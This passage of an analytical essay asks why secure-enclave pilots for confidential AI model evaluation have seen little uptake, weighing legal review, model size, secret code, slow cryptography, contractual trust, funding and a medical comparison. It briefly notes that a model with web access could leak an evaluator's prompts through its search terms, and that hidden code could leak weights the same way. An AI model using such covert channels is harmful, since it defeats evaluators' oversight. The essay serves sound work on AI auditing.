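An auditor who checks controls spends much of their time reading documents, watching procedures and questioning staff. An enclave would help only if the auditor also ran secret tests on the model. So the accord may lead to many more audits without creating any demand for the methods tested in the pilots.

### Lawyers and code reviewers

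The people who ran the enclave pilots mainly blame legal agreements and code review, and approval took up almost all of the 28-minute session in 2024. *Designing for Secure Enclave Collaboration* had reached a similar view through interviews, describing the main friction as "interpretive and organizational".

The evidence is fair for code review. It is weak for legal agreements because lawyers had little to protect in the 2024 test and the Gemini team did not publish how long its lawyers took.

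Whether an enclave takes too much work also depends on the alternative. Someone who tests a model through an API signs a contract too, but doesn't have to submit code for the company to approve, as an enclave requires. For deeper access, an enclave can take less work than the alternative. A company that invites an evaluator onto its premises has to vet the person and supervise the visit, and remote access at Dailymotion spared both sides a long legal review. Human work therefore explains quite well why evaluators don't replace a simple API test with an enclave. It explains less well why evaluators who want to look inside the model don't use one, since they face a lot of paperwork anyway.

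Companies could also do some of the review only once. The UK institute writes its tests with Inspect, an open-source framework it built for itself and other evaluators. A company that had already read one version of Inspect could recognise that version by its fingerprint the next time and read only what was new. Trask and colleagues have a similar long-run goal of standard procedures with almost no human overhead.

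### Large models and secret code

The participants also name technical obstacles. Both enclave pilots ran on a single H100 chip, and the largest models would need dozens of chips working together under encryption. Until someone builds and tests such a cluster, evaluators cannot use an enclave to run the biology prompts on the strongest available model.

Size cannot be the whole explanation, because companies also sell small models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. If size were the main obstacle, tests of small commercial models should have followed soon after the 2024 test, yet the first came almost two years later. Evaluators may not have thought the procedure worth building for small models because they worry most about the strongest ones. That is plausible for dangerous biology, but less so for harmful chatbot answers, which were the subject of both Gemini evaluations and matter in any model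 people use, whatever its size.

The other obstacle is proprietary inference code. AVERI ran its test without inspecting all of Google's code, so secrecy need not prevent testing, but it does reduce the benefit to the evaluator. An evaluator who already has a no-logging contract may not think the extra protection is worth weeks of preparation.

### Why the pilots did not rely on mathematics alone

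None of the pilots ran a model under secure multi-party computation, homomorphic encryption or zero-knowledge proofs. The most likely reason is that these methods are slow, though this is an inference, since the Gemini team doesn't compare its enclave with them. Rajore and colleagues measured 12.3 seconds per item for a 7-billion-parameter model under multi-party computation. If the time and data transfer grew in proportion to the number of parameters, a trillion-parameter model would take about 29 minutes per item. The 1,000 biology prompts would then take 20 days, and the two machines would exchange about 5.5 million gigabytes.

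These methods may have become much faster since 2024. A hundredfold improvement would cut the 20 days to about five hours, which is acceptable for a fixed list of questions. The methods would still be too slow for tests of agents, where the model acts step by step. At that speed, a test with 1,000 tasks and 200 calls to the model in each would take almost six weeks on the same pair of machines. Homomorphic encryption is slow too, and even a fast zero-knowledge proof would leave the biology prompts visible to the company.

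### A promise may be enough

Another explanation is that evaluators can usually manage without the technology. The participants don't give this reason, and would have little interest in doing so, but the Gemini team accepts that contracts and no-logging rules have worked for a long time. It objects that they depend on trust and could fail by accident.

Government tests have also been fairly low-stakes for the companies. The UK institute wrote that the science was too young for outside evaluations to certify a system as safe, and described itself as a constructive partner to developers. A company that expects feedback from a test has little reason to steal the questions. It would have more reason if a regulator could block a release because of a bad score.

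Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of the 31 models it examined. Published benchmarks can reach training data through the web without anyone breaking a contract, so such findings are weak evidence of how often companies break no-logging promises. Good evidence would be hard to collect because the companies hold the logs.

An evaluator can also write new prompts for each test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 biology prompts cost $100,000 in experts' time, and that the first enclave test costs $500,000 in lawyers and engineers and each later one $20,000. After seven tests, writing new prompts each time would have cost $700,000, and using the enclave would have cost $720,000, including one set of prompts. The enclave is cheaper from the eighth test on. An evaluator who tests two or three models a year would take about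 three years to reach that point, and by then the prompts might be out of date.

Disposable prompts make scores harder to compare over time. If this year's model gets a different set from last year's, a higher score may only mean that the new questions were easier. An evaluator who wants to track one ability from year to year needs to reuse at least some questions.

Simpler substitutes for these methods fail most clearly when the test questions are dangerous or classified. The UK institute notes that working out how an attack might happen often requires highly sensitive information about methods and threat actors. A security service would not type such information into a company's API on the strength of the company's promise. Even then, evaluators can substitute a harmless task that requires similar skills. The EU code lists such proxy tests for classified material as an example evaluation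 method. The UK institute also uses proxies, but warns that experts have to check that they measure the right thing.

### Tests that an enclave cannot easily hold

Many frontier audits also involve more than sending questions to a model. The UK institute's staff try to bring out a model's full abilities by giving it extra training on the subject being tested, breaking its safeguards, and building software that lets it use files or the internet. They also have experts talk to the model and study how well people perform with its help. Some of these methods are poorly suited to enclaves, though the institute did not give them as a reason for avoiding enclaves.

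Internet access is the hardest thing to provide inside an enclave, because an enclave keeps secrets by blocking or tightly limiting outgoing messages, and every web search is an outgoing message. A model that can search freely could leak parts of the evaluator's prompts in its search terms, and hidden code could leak the weights the same way. An evaluator could copy some websites into the enclave in advance, but then the test would no longer show what the model does on the real internet.

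Other agent tests are easier to run entirely inside an enclave. The UK institute often gives a model "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to break into a target computer and find a hidden piece of text. The target can be a simulated machine inside the same enclave, and the result is a yes or no.

Extra training is possible in principle, but it takes more memory than running the model, so the largest model that fits on one chip is even smaller. It also creates new weights, which the two sides have to agree to delete. The company would probably need to supply its own training software, which would raise the problem of secret code again.

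For experts to talk with the model, the company would have to let the enclave send out answers throughout the session. The Gemini pilot came close to this, because AVERI's staff received the model's answers. A study with dozens of volunteers would require the enclave to run like an ordinary chat service for days or weeks.

These obstacles explain why the institute runs its slower, more searching tests outside enclaves, but not why it runs the automated first tier outside them too. That tier consists largely of questions with a marking scheme, which is what both enclave pilots ran. Timing may matter more for these tests. They take a few days, and under the American order the whole review lasts 30 days. If lawyers and code reviewers need several weeks to approve an enclave, the model will be on sale before the test begins. A standing agreement between an institute and a company, signed long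 before a model is ready, would solve much of this problem.

### The company decides

Beers and Toner treat companies' unwillingness as the main remaining obstacle. The field's history gives this view some support, since companies and their trade groups have resisted compulsory outside tests. When the third draft of the EU code appeared in March 2025, some industry bodies called its external risk assessments "burdensome", according to *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally*, a blog post by the law firm Slaughter and May.

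Yet requiring companies to admit auditors would not by itself lead them to use enclaves. A company can comply with the EU code by offering evaluators an API and honoring a promise not to keep their prompts. Outside tests could therefore become much more common without any change in method. A rule would directly affect the use of enclaves only if it required companies to prove that they could not read the prompts, rather than promise not to keep them.

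The pilots are also evidence that the importance of the owner's veto can be overstated, since Google, Anthropic, LinkedIn and Dailymotion all took part without being legally required to. Trask and colleagues suggest that companies have reason to want such tests because a good score means more when nobody can suspect that the questions leaked. This may appeal to a company whose results people doubt, but it gives little incentive to one whose customers already accept its published scores, and none to one that expects to do badly.

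### One nonprofit, its funders and the signs of growth

OpenMined's software ran the social media pilot, the 2024 enclave test and the Gemini evaluations, and the nonprofit relies heavily on one grantmaker. Open Philanthropy, which has a programme on risks from advanced AI, has given it about $17 million in three grants. One was $28,320 for early research. A later one, described in Open Philanthropy's *OpenMined software for AI audits*, was $6 million for software that lets outside auditors work with advanced AI systems. The largest was $10,943,400 over two years to use PySyft and secure enclaves for evaluations of frontier models, according to the foundation Good Ventures. OpenMined has had other backers, including Google and Microsoft, and a Sloan Foundation grant, described in *Open Collective Foundation*, covered its core running costs for two years.

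Dependence on OpenMined could make the approach fragile. If the funder changed priorities, or a handful of engineers left, there might be nobody to run the next pilot. But this possible future problem doesn't explain the low uptake so far, since funding has grown with each grant. PySyft is open source and several cloud companies rent out enclaves, so another organisation could enter the field if AI companies or governments were willing to pay for it. The dependence on OpenMined looks more like a result of weak demand than a cause of it.

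Although large for this field, the funding is small compared with the cost of auditing. The biggest grant, for work on enclaves, provides about $5.5 million a year, enough for roughly 9 to 18 audits at AVERI's lowest level of assurance. The same funder, Open Philanthropy, has put much less into purely mathematical methods. Its grant list, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, includes $615,000 for work on zero-knowledge proofs for AI audits at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, about an eighteenth of the enclave grant.

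In March 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology announced a research agreement between its Center for AI Standards and Innovation and OpenMined (*CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*, 2026). The two will study how to evaluate AI systems when the data, model or benchmark must stay confidential, for reasons such as trade secrets and national security. The results will feed into voluntary standards.

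The agreement shows intent more than use, because the notice names no model, company or test. The notice's only example of what the standards might measure is how much AI raises workers' productivity. A study of that would depend mostly on workplace records, and would resemble the LinkedIn pilot more than a test of a secret model. OpenMined's methods are most mature for that kind of data, so this part of the agreement could produce results fairly soon.

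The clearest case of use is in medicine. MLCommons, the consortium behind the AILuminate prompts, also runs MedPerf, a platform for testing medical AI on patient data that never leaves the institution holding it. Sending a model to each hospital protects patient data but can expose the model. The test of encrypted imaging models that preceded the Gemini pilot addressed this by combining MedPerf with Google's Confidential Space. Rene Kolga of Google co-wrote both the account of that test and the Gemini paper.

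Comparing frontier AI with medicine helps to distinguish between the possible explanations. A hospital usually cannot hand over patients' scans in return for a promise of confidentiality, because of privacy law and its duty to patients. The model's maker also wants the test, since a model that works on one hospital's scans may fail on another's. Both sides therefore need the result, and neither has an easy way to get it. A frontier AI company, by contrast, can get a respectable score from an ordinary API test, and often only the evaluator minds that this exposes the prompts.

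MedPerf therefore supports the explanation that promises are good enough for most frontier audits, and that people adopt the technology where they are not. Governments' interest fits this too, because they have questions they cannot send to a company. MedPerf also counts against legal work being the decisive barrier, since hospitals have plenty of lawyers. It shows that the technology can spread without a law requiring audits, provided both sides want the answer.

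MedPerf provides little evidence about the technical obstacles to auditing frontier models. Medical imaging models are usually far smaller than frontier language models and do not need to search the internet during a test. Even if MedPerf succeeded in every hospital that joined, that would not show whether an enclave can hold a model with a trillion parameters.
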